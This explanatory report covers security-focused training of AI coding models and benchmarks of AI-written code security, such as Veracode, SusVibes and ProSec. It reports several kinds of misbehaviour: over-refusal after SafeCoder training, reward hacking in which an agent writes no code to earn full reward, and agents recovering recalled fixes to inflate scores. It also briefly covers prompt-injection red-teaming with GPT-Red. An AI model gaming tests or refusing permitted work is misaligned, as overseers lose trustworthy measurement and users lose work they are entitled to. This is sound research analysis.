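
Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, an undated product page, advertises "security-tuned models" without explaining the tuning. It also says that Claude "checks its own edits as it writes" and fixes problems in the same session, which is the closest Anthropic comes to a claim about new code. A developer can get a model to do this with an instruction or a review tool, so the statement is not evidence of training. The page gives no figures for how many flaws the checks catch.

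### OpenAI's first model trained to find flaws

OpenAI's account changed within two months. In December 2025, OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was investing in making its models better at defensive security work and was building tools for auditing and patching code. It also acknowledged that attack and defence often draw on the same knowledge and techniques. Eight days later, in *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025), it presented that model's stronger security skills as a result of general progress.

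OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) called the new model "the first we've directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". OpenAI doesn't say that it directly trained the model to exploit or repair vulnerabilities, or to avoid them in the code it writes, although the model's main job is to write software.

GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity, the level below Critical. A model can be rated High if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could automate a whole attack, and said it added stronger safeguards as a precaution.

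The published scores don't isolate the effect of the direct training. On OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.6%, up from 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex. But it improved even more on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of command-line work, where the score rose from 64.0% to 77.3%. The capture-the-flag challenges take place in a Linux environment, so better command-line skills could explain much of the improvement. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering on real code bases, the score rose only from 56.4% to 56.8%. The capture-the-flag challenges also test the whole process of breaking in, while the training OpenAI described was for finding flaws.

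OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores are hard to compare even with one another. In December, the company reported that they had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. It then described GPT-5.2-Codex as another jump, yet the February table lists that model at 67.4%. The two sets of figures must come from different versions of the test or different scoring rules, so readers can't compare them to see what changed when OpenAI began direct training.

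### Training a model to accept more requests, or fewer

Some of OpenAI's security training affects which requests a model will accept. A model may be able to demonstrate a flaw but refuse because the request looks like an attack. This frustrates defenders, who often need a working demonstration to check that a patch works.

In April 2026, OpenAI introduced a variant of GPT-5.4 that it described as "trained to be cyber-permissive" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, this variant could also analyse compiled software without its source code. A preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says the company trained the preview mainly to be more permissive, did not intend it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5, and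 did not expect it to score higher on every test.

OpenAI illustrated the difference with a published flaw in a widely used web framework. The standard GPT-5.5 declined to write a demonstration of the flaw. When the user was a verified defender, GPT-5.5 wrote one that ran against a local test server but declined to try it on a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber also agreed to try it on a live address.

The full version arrived in June, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes it as both more permissive and more capable. OpenAI called it its strongest model yet for finding vulnerabilities and helping to patch them. The three scores it published compare the model with GPT-5.5:

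| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro (finding flaws and proving them) | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| ExploitGym (turning known flaws into working exploits) | 25.95% | 39.5% |

The largest gain by far was in building exploits, and the announcement has no score for patches. OpenAI doesn't describe the training behind the added skill or say whether fewer refusals contributed to the gains. A model that refuses a task fails it, so getting a model to refuse less often can raise its score even if it has learned nothing new.

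Permissive models can help a company repair its products, but even less permissive models rarely refuse to write a download page. There is no reason to expect a model that is more willing to demonstrate flaws to check file paths more carefully when it writes code. Any benefit to new code would have to come from the model's added skill.

By contrast, OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more and to respect restrictions more closely. It attributes the improvement to several long-running projects, from changes early in training to more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning. The link from test results to training is unusually clear here, because the break-in at Hugging Face and the evidence of Astra's hacking skill gave OpenAI reasons to strengthen this part of its training. OpenAI doesn't explain where the hacking skill came from.

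OpenAI also trains models to attack other models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training an attacker together with a varied group of defenders, then using the attacker to make GPT-5.6 better at resisting prompt injection. In prompt injection, instructions hidden in a web page or file hijack a model. This training aims to protect the model itself, not to keep vulnerabilities out of the code it writes.

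### Google's specialised models

Google has developed separate models for security. In April 2025, *Google announces Sec-Gemini v1, a new experimental cybersecurity model* (Burzstein and Tishchenko, 2025) presented an early attempt, citing the familiar imbalance between attackers and defenders as the reason for it.

Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber followed in July 2026. It is a lightweight model that Google built on Gemini 3.5 Flash and fine-tuned for security work, including finding and validating flaws (Popa and Flynn, 2026). Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026) says it was also fine-tuned for patching, and that Google planned to offer it to governments and trusted partners through a limited pilot. Popa and Flynn warn that AI agents are becoming able to find flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Cost was one of Google's reasons for building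 a small model, since a company that wants to scan all its code repeatedly needs one it can afford to run.

The one report on the training material comes from Build Fast with AI, a commercial blog. It says Google used OSV.dev, a database of more than 700,000 recorded vulnerabilities, and over ten years of results from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds unusual inputs to open-source programs to make them crash. The claim needs confirmation from Google, but the material would suit the model's stated purpose, because a record that links a crash to the patch that stopped it can teach a model to recognise and repair the flaw.

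Developers could also use the same records, collected for finding flaws, to train models to write code. They could turn any well-documented patch into a code-writing task, as *SecureVibe* does.

Google's customers use the model through CodeMender, an agent that finds, verifies and patches flaws. According to Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*, the agent puts a specially tuned harness around a language model, with prompts, skills and coordinating software designed by Google DeepMind. A good result from CodeMender could therefore come as much from the harness as from the fine-tuning. To separate their effects, Google would need to run Gemini 3.5 Flash and its Cyber version in the same harness on the same flaws.

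### Stated training and published results

The table sets the developers' statements beside the results they published with them.

| Developer and model | Stated training | What the developer measured | Secure writing among the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (October 2025) | Finding and patching flaws; testing simulated infrastructure | Hacking challenges; reproducing and discovering flaws; similarity of patches to human fixes | No |
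| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | No explicit training for its hacking skills | Firefox exploits; severity of crashes in open-source projects | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Finding flaws | Hacking challenges; general coding and computer use | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5-Cyber (May and June 2026) | Accepting more security requests; no method given for the added skill | Reproducing, finding and exploiting flaws | No |
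| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Refusing misuse and respecting restrictions; no explanation of its hacking skill | Exploit building; refusals; unauthorised actions | No |
| Google, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber (July 2026) | Finding, validating and patching flaws | Unclear | Unclear |

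## How secure AI-written code is, and how that is measured

The best combination of model and harness produced code that worked and avoided a known flaw in 37% of tasks on a test built from real software projects. The best models avoided such a flaw in 73% of tasks on a test of short fill-in-the-gap functions. The results date from September and October 2026. The tests set different kinds of tasks and judge the answers differently, so each score is hard to interpret without knowing the method behind it.

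### Searching short functions for flaws

Static analysis searches code for flaws without running it. Veracode sells tools that do this, and since July 2025 it has used one to track the security of AI-written code. The July 2026 edition of its *GenAI Code Security Report* describes 80 tasks. Each is a single function with part of its body replaced by a comment describing what the code there should do. The model writes the missing code from a prompt that never mentions security, and the analyser checks the result for one particular flaw.

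The tasks cover four kinds of flaw in Java, JavaScript, C# and Python, with five tasks for each combination of flaw and language. In SQL injection, a user's text becomes part of a database command. In cross-site scripting, it runs as code in a web page. In log injection, it adds false entries to the program's logs. The remaining tasks test whether the model picks an outdated encryption method.

Veracode chose these flaws because a programmer can meet each request safely or unsafely, and because its analyser detects them accurately. It left out path flaws like the one in the download function because the model is given only one function, which doesn't show which paths the application should allow.

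Veracode can easily repeat the test on every new model. It checks that the finished function compiles but not that it does its job, so a useless function can pass. The analyser ignores the order of statements and the conditions under which they run, so in principle it could report a flaw in a function that rejects dangerous text before using it. Veracode trusts its own product on these four flaws and doesn't review the results by hand.

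### The October 2026 results

On 29 October, Veracode (2026) announced an average pass rate of 62%, up from 56% in July, and called it the first meaningful gain since the series began. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place at 73%. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, sets the two editions side by side:

| Kind of flaw | July 2026 | October 2026 |
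|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |
| Headline average | 56% | 62% |

Veracode describes a score of 73% as a record, beating a previous high of 68%, but its July report lists 72% for the older GPT-5 Mini. The test has 80 tasks, each worth 1.25 points, so the new score is ahead by one task at most.

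The set of models also changed, from 11 in July to 18 in October. The six-point rise is therefore a difference between two groups of models and doesn't show that any particular model improved. It is still useful to someone choosing among current models.

The rows of the table also don't average to the headline figure. Vonk points out that the four October categories average 50.4% and the four languages average 52.9%. Every category has 20 tasks in the July design, so the average across categories should equal the headline figure if both cover the same models.

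The July report has the same gap, and its figures point to a likely reason. The 11 new models' scores average 56%, but the report gives averages of 52% for general-purpose models and 51% for coding models, and no mixture of those two groups can average 56%. The breakdowns must cover a larger set of models, probably every model since the series began.

If the October breakdowns work the same way, they understate recent change, because 18 newcomers barely move an average over all their predecessors. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) put the number of models evaluated by then at more than 150. Suppose 150 earlier models averaged 15.4% on cross-site scripting, the July figure before rounding, and 18 new ones with an average of x raised the total to 18%:

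(150 × 15.4 + 18 × x) / 168 = 18

This gives x ≈ 40, or about 40% for the new models on cross-site scripting. The same calculation gives them about 93% on weak cryptography, 94% on SQL injection and 14% on log injection. These four numbers average 60%, close to the headline figure. The cross-site scripting estimate is rough, because rounding alone could shift it by about five points and Veracode hasn't published its weighting. If it is roughly right, new models have improved a lot on cross-site scripting and hardly at all on log injection.

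### Why log injection hardly improves

Two short functions show what makes log injection different:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))

def report_failure(log, name):
    log.warning("Failed login: " + name)
```

The question mark in `find_user` keeps the value of `name` separate from the database command, so the function is safe from SQL injection wherever `name` comes from. A model can learn this pattern and use it everywhere.

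`report_failure` is safe only if `name` can't contain a line break. A user who types the name can use a line break to end the log entry early and add a second line that looks genuine. There is no danger if the program picks the name from a fixed list. The function doesn't show where the name came from, so a programmer has to trace it back through the functions that passed it along, perhaps as far as a database and the web form that filled it. Removing or encoding line breaks before writing the entry is then an easy fix.

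Cross-site scripting also depends on where data comes from, but Vonk notes that its fix is nearly always the same pattern and that modern web frameworks apply it by default. A model trained on recent code can learn this pattern without tracing where data comes from, but logging has no equally common safe default.

Veracode's test can't establish its claim that the weakness is an architectural limitation that more training data won't solve, because the model sees only one function and can't open other files. Even a perfect programmer with the same information would have to guess where a value such as `name` came from. The programmer could clean every value just in case, but the low scores show that models rarely do. Testing whether models can trace data through a program requires giving them the whole program.

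### Running the code and attacking it

Other researchers run the generated code. They first check that it works as requested, then run security tests or real attacks against it. *BaxBench* (2025) tests models on writing the complete server side of a web application. It has 392 tasks, one for each pairing of 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. Even the strongest of the 11 models tested rarely produced code that was both correct and secure, though those models are now nearly two years old.

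*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) moved the test into large existing projects. Its benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks in its current version and covers 79 kinds of weakness. The tested agents build features rather than repair flaws, although summaries of the benchmark disagree on this. To make each task, the researchers take the version of a project from just before a known vulnerability was fixed. One AI agent deletes the code for the affected feature, including the vulnerable code, and another writes an ordinary request for that feature without mentioning security.

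The security tests come from the developers who made the original fix. For each task, the researchers confirm three things:

- With the feature deleted, the project fails both the functional and the security tests.
- With the old vulnerable code restored, it passes the functional tests and fails the security tests.
- With the fixed code, it passes everything.

They also read every security test and rewrote those that would have rejected a safe solution merely for differing from the original.

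The average project has 236,000 lines of code, and the average solution is 175 lines long. Each feature has about 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests. A pass therefore means that the code resists one historical flaw, but the code may contain others that nobody tested for.

SusVibes is harsh in another respect, because every task comes from a place where a human developer wrote vulnerable code. The original developers would therefore score 0% by design. A low score shows that agents often write vulnerable code where people did too, but it can't show whether agents write less secure code than people do in general.

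The best combination in the paper was Claude Sonnet 4 running in SWE-agent, an academic research harness. Its code worked in 57% of tasks and was both working and secure in 11.8% of them. Naming the relevant kind of weakness in the request made the code more secure but lowered functional correctness by about seven percentage points, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that such hints don't solve the problem. Xu and colleagues had seen a clear gain from similar hints on a different benchmark.

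### The latest Agent Security League scores

Endor Labs uses SusVibes for a public ranking, the Agent Security League. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* describes a version with 200 tasks from 108 Python projects. The company has sometimes called these "vulnerability-fixing tasks", which describes their origin but not what the agent does. Unlike the paper's prompt, the company's prompt includes an instruction to follow security best practices, but it doesn't mention that a known flaw is involved.

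The ranking uses two scores. The functional pass rate (FuncPass) is the share of tasks where the code passes the functional tests. The secure pass rate (SecPass) is the share where it passes the security tests as well. The newest scores come from Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, published on 8 September:

| Harness and model | FuncPass | SecPass | Secure share of working code |
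|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32% |

The last column is SecPass divided by FuncPass, which gives the share of working solutions that are also secure. It is 32.4 / 73.7 = 44% for Opus 5 and 37.4 / 87.2 = 43% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's working code was no more likely to be secure, but it leads by five points on SecPass because more of its solutions counted as working. Astra wrote more working code than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the secure share of that code was also higher, at 42% compared with 30%.

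The secure share is closer to the risk a user faces, because people notice broken code and discard it. Of Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions, 89 still had the flaw. Haynes gives an example from the compiler for the Vyper programming language. Its code has to copy an array's contents before it records the array's new length. If those two lines are in the wrong order, every functional test still passes, but the program can write outside the memory it is allowed to use.

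The secure share can mislead too. A stronger model gets harder features working, and those may also be more difficult to secure. Its secure share could be no higher than a weaker model's even if its code is more secure on the tasks both can do. Comparing only the tasks where both models' code worked would avoid this problem.

### Fixes recalled from training data

SusVibes draws on public projects, so a model may have seen the official fix during training. In *Claude Fable 5*, Compagna (2026) reports a solution for the numerical library NumPy that matched the official code character for character over 34 lines, including an unusual comment. In another project, the model added a comment citing the flaw's CVE number, which was not in the task or the code.

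Endor Labs revised its scoring in June 2026 after agents had inflated several results by recovering existing fixes instead of working them out. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes an audit that confirmed 182 such cases. In 137 of them, the model recalled the fix from training. In others, the agent searched the project's history or the web, and in six it found a repaired copy of the code elsewhere in its working environment. An automated check flags suspicious solutions, a language model then judges each one, and confirmed cases count as failures.

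The audit also found a scoring error. The old rule counted how many tests failed without checking which ones. For the image library Pillow, it allowed three failures because some tests were known to be unreliable. One solution passed with two failures, even though one of them was the security test.

Under the revised rules, the SecPass score for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code fell from 23.5% to 14.5%, and the score for GPT-5.4 in Codex rose by 4.5 points. Scores published before June therefore can't be compared directly with those published after.

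Excluding recalled fixes gives a better forecast of how a model will do on new code, because a company writing a new feature has no official fix for the model to remember. There is still a reasonable case for counting them, since human programmers also reuse what they remember and users don't care how a model arrived at safe code. Detecting recall depends on visible traces such as copied comments, so it may miss cases where a model remembers the idea of a fix but expresses it in fresh code.

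### Whether Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 were scored alike

The treatment of recall matters a great deal for the comparison at the top of the ranking. Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, gives both models' scores with recalled solutions counted and with them struck out:

| Model | FuncPass, recall counted | FuncPass, recall removed | SecPass, recall counted | SecPass, recall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
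| Claude Opus 5 | 92.2% | 73.7% | 46.4% | 32.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.9% | 87.2% | 41.3% | 37.4% |

When recalled solutions are counted, the two models produce almost the same amount of working code, so most of Fable 5.1's advantage in working code comes from having fewer solutions excluded for recall. Opus 5 also has the higher SecPass on this count, with a secure share of 50% against 44% for Fable 5.1.

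The percentages fit a total of 179 tasks, which would mean Endor Labs left out 21 of the 200. It excludes tasks whose security tests require details that nobody could reasonably guess, such as the exact wording of an error message. If the total is 179, Opus 5 lost 33 working solutions to the recall rule, 25 of them secure, and Fable 5.1 lost 12, seven of them secure.

Counting a recalled solution as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task without recalling the solution. *Sonnet 5 vs Fable 5* (Compagna, 2026) instead left such tasks out of the total for two other models. Under that rule, Opus 5 would have 58 secure solutions in about 146 tasks, and Fable 5.1 would have 67 in about 167. Both come to 40%, so the five-point lead disappears.

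The two runs were otherwise similar but not identical. Both models worked on the same tasks in Claude Code, but in different versions of it. Opus 5 ran out of time on 15 tasks and had to resume some of them, while Fable 5.1 finished all of its tasks. Endor Labs also added a check of how each solution developed during editing, to catch models that start from a remembered fix and then diverge from it. It is unclear whether Opus 5's run went through the same check. With only one run per model on each task, the published lead of nine tasks is too small to show that Fable 5.1 writes safer code than Opus 5.

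### The same model in a different harness

In June, Claude Fable 5 reached a SecPass of 19.0% in Claude Code and 29% in Cursor, a code editor with its own agent. Its FuncPass was 59.8% in Claude Code and 72.6% in Cursor. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports 25 tasks that only the Cursor version solved securely. In 13 of them, the Claude Code version also produced working code but left the flaw open. The reverse happened in three cases.

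The Cursor solutions were usually more thorough. In Aodh, an alarm service for cloud systems, both versions correctly handled a secret identifier when storing it in a web address, but only the Cursor version also removed the identifier from the addresses the service sends back to users. To do that, the agent had to follow data through the program, which is the skill Veracode thinks models lack.

Another task had the same flaw as the download function. LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, stores files under names that users supply. The Cursor and Claude Code versions both resolved each path and checked that it stayed inside the right folder before reading, writing or deleting a file. The Cursor version and Claude Code's first draft also made this check when listing files, but the harness rejected Claude Code's draft because the model hadn't yet opened the file it was about to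 overwrite. When the model rewrote the code, it left out the check for listing files.

This example also shows how strict a security test can be. In the Claude Code version, a hostile request for a listing matched no files, so it is hard to see what an attacker would have gained.

Cursor isn't better for every model. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 15.6% in Cursor and 19.6% in Claude Code, largely because 65 of its 200 Cursor runs initially timed out. Compagna recalculated the scores without recalled solutions and without tasks where either model had timed out:

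| Model | SecPass in Cursor | SecPass in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.0% | 22.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.1% | 25.6% |

The harness made almost no difference to Sonnet 5's score but a large difference to Fable 5's. The two columns cover different sets of tasks, and Cursor served a mixture of versions with and without extended thinking during the Fable 5 run, so the harness may not explain all of the difference. Still, a League score measures a model and harness together, which matters when comparing these scores with hacking skill.

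### The Kabanov study

In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report published a comparison of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports that the comparison used 200 tasks from SusVibes and CyberSecEval, an older benchmark of short snippets. The models' code worked in 83% to 95% of tasks, and it both worked and avoided the targeted flaw in 24% to 36%. In one of the tests, the model that most often produced working code ranked last on security.

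Researchers had run CyberSecEval on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023, so newer models could be compared with them. Those older models produced working code in 44% to 61% of tasks. Since then, models have improved much faster at writing working code than at writing secure code.

Kabanov also tested ways to make the code more secure. An instruction to follow security best practices, like the one in the League's prompt, added between one and eight points on the SusVibes tasks. Telling the models to reason harder didn't improve security, and it halved the number of working solutions. Having the model first write a threat model, an account of what an attacker might try, raised the share of answers that were both working and secure to 43–49%. A separate security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%. The extra steps used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone.

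In several cases Kabanov examined, the model named the exact defence in its plan but then wrote code without it. When asked directly, models could often identify the right protection, which fits the experiments by Xu and colleagues. Many of the flaws were public before the models were trained, but the models still reproduced them. The Opus 5 results show that recall helps on some tasks, but training on reports of a flaw doesn't reliably prevent a model from repeating it.

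### Easier tasks and interested sponsors

Scores are much higher on everyday web applications. Ong and Vikati (2026) asked Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 to build the same application, with logins, file uploads and search, and left the security choices to the agents. They then ran 33 attacks on each version. Both agents scored 92% to 96% with FastAPI, a Python framework, and 73% to 75% with Next.js, a JavaScript one. About half the gap came from protections that FastAPI supplies automatically. A company can get safer code from the same model by choosing a framework with better defaults.

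These percentages count blocked attacks, while SecPass counts whole tasks. An application that blocks 94% of 33 attacks still lets about two through, so it would count as insecure under a pass-or-fail rule like the League's.

Most of the recent figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Veracode sells scanners and uses its own to judge the code. Endor Labs offers a product on the same page as its ranking. Checkmarx, another security company, paid for the Kabanov study, though it says it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions. All three benefit if customers believe that AI-written code needs checking, and this could influence the results through the choice of tasks and scoring rules.

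The academic results give some protection against this. A European Union project and the Swiss government funded *BaxBench*, and most of the SusVibes team works at universities. Endor Labs also reran one combination from the SusVibes paper, Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent, and found that 55.3% of its solutions worked and 7.8% were secure. Zhao and colleagues had reported 57% and 11.8%. The two groups used different versions of the benchmark, which may explain the difference, but both found that most of the working code was vulnerable.

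## Training on flaws found by attacking the model

A developer can turn a model's own insecure code into training material. The developer writes ordinary requests that tend to bring out a flaw, such as the one-line request for a download function, and keeps the answers that lack the path check. A model then repairs those answers, and preference training teaches the original model to favour the repaired versions. OpenAI's GPT-Red uses a similar loop against prompt injection. University groups developed the main methods for training against insecure code, mostly using small open models because the training needs access to a model's weights.

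### SVEN and SafeCoder

The earliest methods used training data from flaws that human programmers had made and fixed. *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) introduced SVEN, which adds a prefix to the model without changing its weights. A prefix is a short learned sequence of numbers that affects the model like extra text placed before the user's request. One prefix steers the model towards secure code and another towards insecure code.

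The researchers selected about 1,600 training programs by hand from security fixes on GitHub. Only the lines that a fix changes matter for security, so training adjusts each prefix to make either the secure or the insecure version of those lines more likely. On all other lines, training penalises any departure from the original model's predictions, which protects the ability to write working code. CodeGen, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, wrote secure code 59.1% of the time. Training on the same programs produced both a secure prefix, which raised this to 92.3%, and an insecure prefix, which lowered it to 36.8%.

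SafeCoder changes the weights. To build its dataset, He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, searched hundreds of millions of GitHub changes for likely security fixes, then used a static analyser to confirm that the flaw had disappeared. One pair consists of two functions that create an encryption key. The secure one uses 2,048 bits and the insecure one 1,024. The training minimises two quantities, or losses:

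L_sec = −Σ m_t · log P(secure token t)

L_vul = −Σ m_t · log(1 − P(insecure token t))

A token is a short piece of text, and P is the probability the model gives it after the request and the preceding code. The mask m_t is 1 where the two programs differ and 0 elsewhere, so only the differing tokens count. An insecure token adds 2.3 to the second loss if the model gives it a 90% probability, and 0.1 if the model gives it 10%.

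Across 60 test scenarios, SafeCoder raised the share of secure code from about 60% to about 90%. But by a later count, the search of 145 million changes yielded only 465 usable fixes. Programmers correct most of their mistakes before saving their work to a shared project, so those mistakes never appear in the public record. The recorded mistakes are also human ones, which may differ from the model's.

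### ProSec

*PROSEC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems by making the model produce the flaws. The method starts with a programming language and a weakness from the CWE catalogue. A general-purpose model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, lists situations in which that weakness tends to arise. It then rewrites ordinary programming requests to fit those situations, without mentioning the weakness or asking for insecure code.

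One original request was for a Java program that finds the first non-repeating character in a string. The new version was for a web application that also shows the user's input on the page. Such an application is vulnerable to cross-site scripting unless it neutralises any code in the input before displaying it. The researchers generated 10,000 requests for each weakness and kept the 2,000 most varied, at a cost of about $5 per weakness.

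The model in training then answers each request several times, and a static analyser picks out the vulnerable answers. The model tries to repair each one using a description of the flaw. The researchers found that a model could often fix a flaw it had just introduced once told about it. Repairs that pass the analyser's check become the preferred answers.

Xu, Su and colleagues rejected the simpler method of using any answer that passed the analyser the first time, because a program can pass by avoiding the task. For example, a model asked to list the files in a folder of the user's choice may write a program that always lists the same example folder. The analyser finds no flaw in this program, but training on it wouldn't teach the model to handle the user's input safely.

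The new requests produced an average of 309 vulnerable programs for each combination of language and weakness, compared with 12 for an ordinary set of programming requests. The claim that ProSec triggers 25 times more vulnerable code comes from this comparison.

ProSec trains on the resulting pairs with an existing preference method called SimPO. For each pair, the loss is:

L = −log σ( (β / |y_w|) · log π(y_w | x) − (β / |y_l|) · log π(y_l | x) − γ )

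Here x is the request, y_w the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, and π(y | x) the probability the model assigns to an answer y. Dividing the logarithm of this probability by |y|, the answer's length in tokens, gives an average per token, so that long answers aren't penalized for their length. The constant β scales the difference between the two averages, and γ is a margin by which the preferred answer should score higher. The function σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1.

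ProSec uses β = 1.5 and γ = 0.5. Suppose the model initially gives the vulnerable answer an average log-probability of −0.6 per token and the repair −0.9. The expression inside σ is 1.5 × (−0.9 + 0.6) − 0.5 = −0.95, and the loss is about 1.28. If training raises the repair to −0.6 and lowers the vulnerable answer to −1.2, the expression becomes 0.4 and the loss falls to about 0.51.

Training only on these pairs would teach the model to add the same protections everywhere, including in programs where they corrupt the output. ProSec therefore adds pairs with the opposite preference. For the original Java request, which involves no web page, the plain program is preferred and the one with web protections is rejected. When the researchers kept only a tenth of these added pairs, vulnerable code fell to about 6%, but the score for working code fell from 43% to 15%. This model would have ranked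 best in the study if the researchers had used only static analysis, which doesn't test whether code works.

The full method did much better on both counts. The table shows the share of vulnerable code on 694 requests from CyberSecEval:

| Model | Before training | Trained on SafeCoder's data | Trained on ProSec's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 50.6% | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 52.0% | 40.3% | 26.0% |

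The headline claim that ProSec makes models 25.2% to 35.4% more secure comes from comparing the last two columns. For CodeLlama, the calculation is (40.33 − 26.04) / 40.33 = 35.4%. Compared with the untrained model, ProSec halved the share of vulnerable code. Both models also became slightly better at ordinary programming tests. On three other small models, the share of vulnerable code fell by 7.3 to 12.5 percentage points.

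ProSec's dataset is about seven times larger than SafeCoder's, which explains some of its advantage. In a smaller test, 33.1% of Phi-3-mini's code was vulnerable after training on SafeCoder's data, 28.9% after training on an equally large sample of ProSec's data, and 25.0% after training on the full ProSec dataset. About half the improvement over SafeCoder therefore came from better examples and half from having more of them.

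Developers can also skip the training and have the model revise each answer until the analyser finds no flaws. Up to five rounds of revision brought the vulnerable share to 26.3%, close to ProSec's result, and up to ten brought it to 19.4%. Revision can therefore work better than training, but every request then takes the user more time and computing.

### PurpCode

*PurpCode* (2025) teaches a model to reason about security rules before it writes. Liu, Diwan and colleagues wanted the model to write secure code and refuse to help with cyberattacks. Their red-teaming started from about 92,000 pieces of possibly vulnerable code. Static analysis confirmed flaws in 7,288 of them, covering 90 CWE entries. The team then used DeepSeek-R1 to turn these into 69,000 requests likely to produce similar flaws. Some requests describe a feature in neutral terms, some supply harmless code whose natural continuation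 is risky, and others ask for changes to code that is already vulnerable.

In the first stage of training, called rule learning, the model receives a request and rules about the relevant weaknesses. For a request to load a YAML file, the rules would point it to Python's safe loading function. The model writes a security analysis, then an answer. It tries each request eight times, and automatic checks select a successful attempt for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning examples leave out the detailed rules, so the model has to learn to recall them.

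The second stage is reinforcement learning. At first, the researchers gave a reward of 1 for a response without vulnerable code and 0 otherwise, and the model learned to get the full reward by writing no code. They then changed the reward to 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal and 0 for vulnerable code, because refusing is right for malicious requests and still better than writing a vulnerability.

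The training algorithm compares each reward r with the rewards of the model's other answers to the same request:

advantage = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose one of four answers is secure, one is a refusal and two are vulnerable. Their rewards are 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, which give advantages of about 1.2, 0.8, −1.0 and −1.0. Training then encourages the refusal as well as the secure answer, even if the request was harmless. But if the other three answers are all secure, the refusal has the lowest reward and training discourages it, which may help explain why the finished model rarely refused harmless requests.

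The security reward doesn't check whether the code works. To preserve the model's ability to write working code, Liu and colleagues mixed in 46,000 ordinary programming tasks, graded automatically by running tests. Other researchers run both functional and security tests and reward code for passing both.

PurpCode's 32-billion-parameter model wrote secure code in 80.8% of CyberSecEval tasks, compared with 67.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 64.5% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Those were leading models in mid-2025, but much stronger ones have since replaced them. A more lasting result comes from an experiment that applied three methods to the same 14-billion-parameter model:

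| Test | Original | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval: secure code, static analysis | 64.9% | 74.4% | 75.5% | 76.6% |
| CodeLMSec: secure code, static analysis | 39.6% | 97.9% | 52.1% | 98.4% |
| CWEval: working and secure code, tests run | 48.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| HumanEval+: working code, tests run | 79.9% | 48.8% | 82.3% | 82.4% |
| Harmless but suspicious-sounding requests answered | 90.1% | 26.3% | 94.3% | 97.9% |

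The model trained with SafeCoder scored 97.9% on CodeLMSec, but it had become much worse at programming and refused most of the harmless requests. SafeCoder was designed for a model's first training on instructions, but this model had already been through that stage, which may explain some of the damage.

PurpCode avoided these problems, but its large gains under static analysis shrank to four points on CWEval, which also tests whether the code works. All four CWEval scores are multiples of 4%, which would fit a test with 25 tasks. If so, PurpCode gained one task and ProSec two. The experiment shows that red-team data can remove patterns that analysers recognise without harming a model's general programming, but it is weak evidence that the model more often writes code that is both secure and functional.

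ProSec taught the model to write more secure code, but it also unexpectedly made the model less likely to respond safely to requests for help with cyberattacks. The share of safe responses fell from 99.1% for the original model to 82.5% for the ProSec version.

### The Amazon Nova AI Challenge

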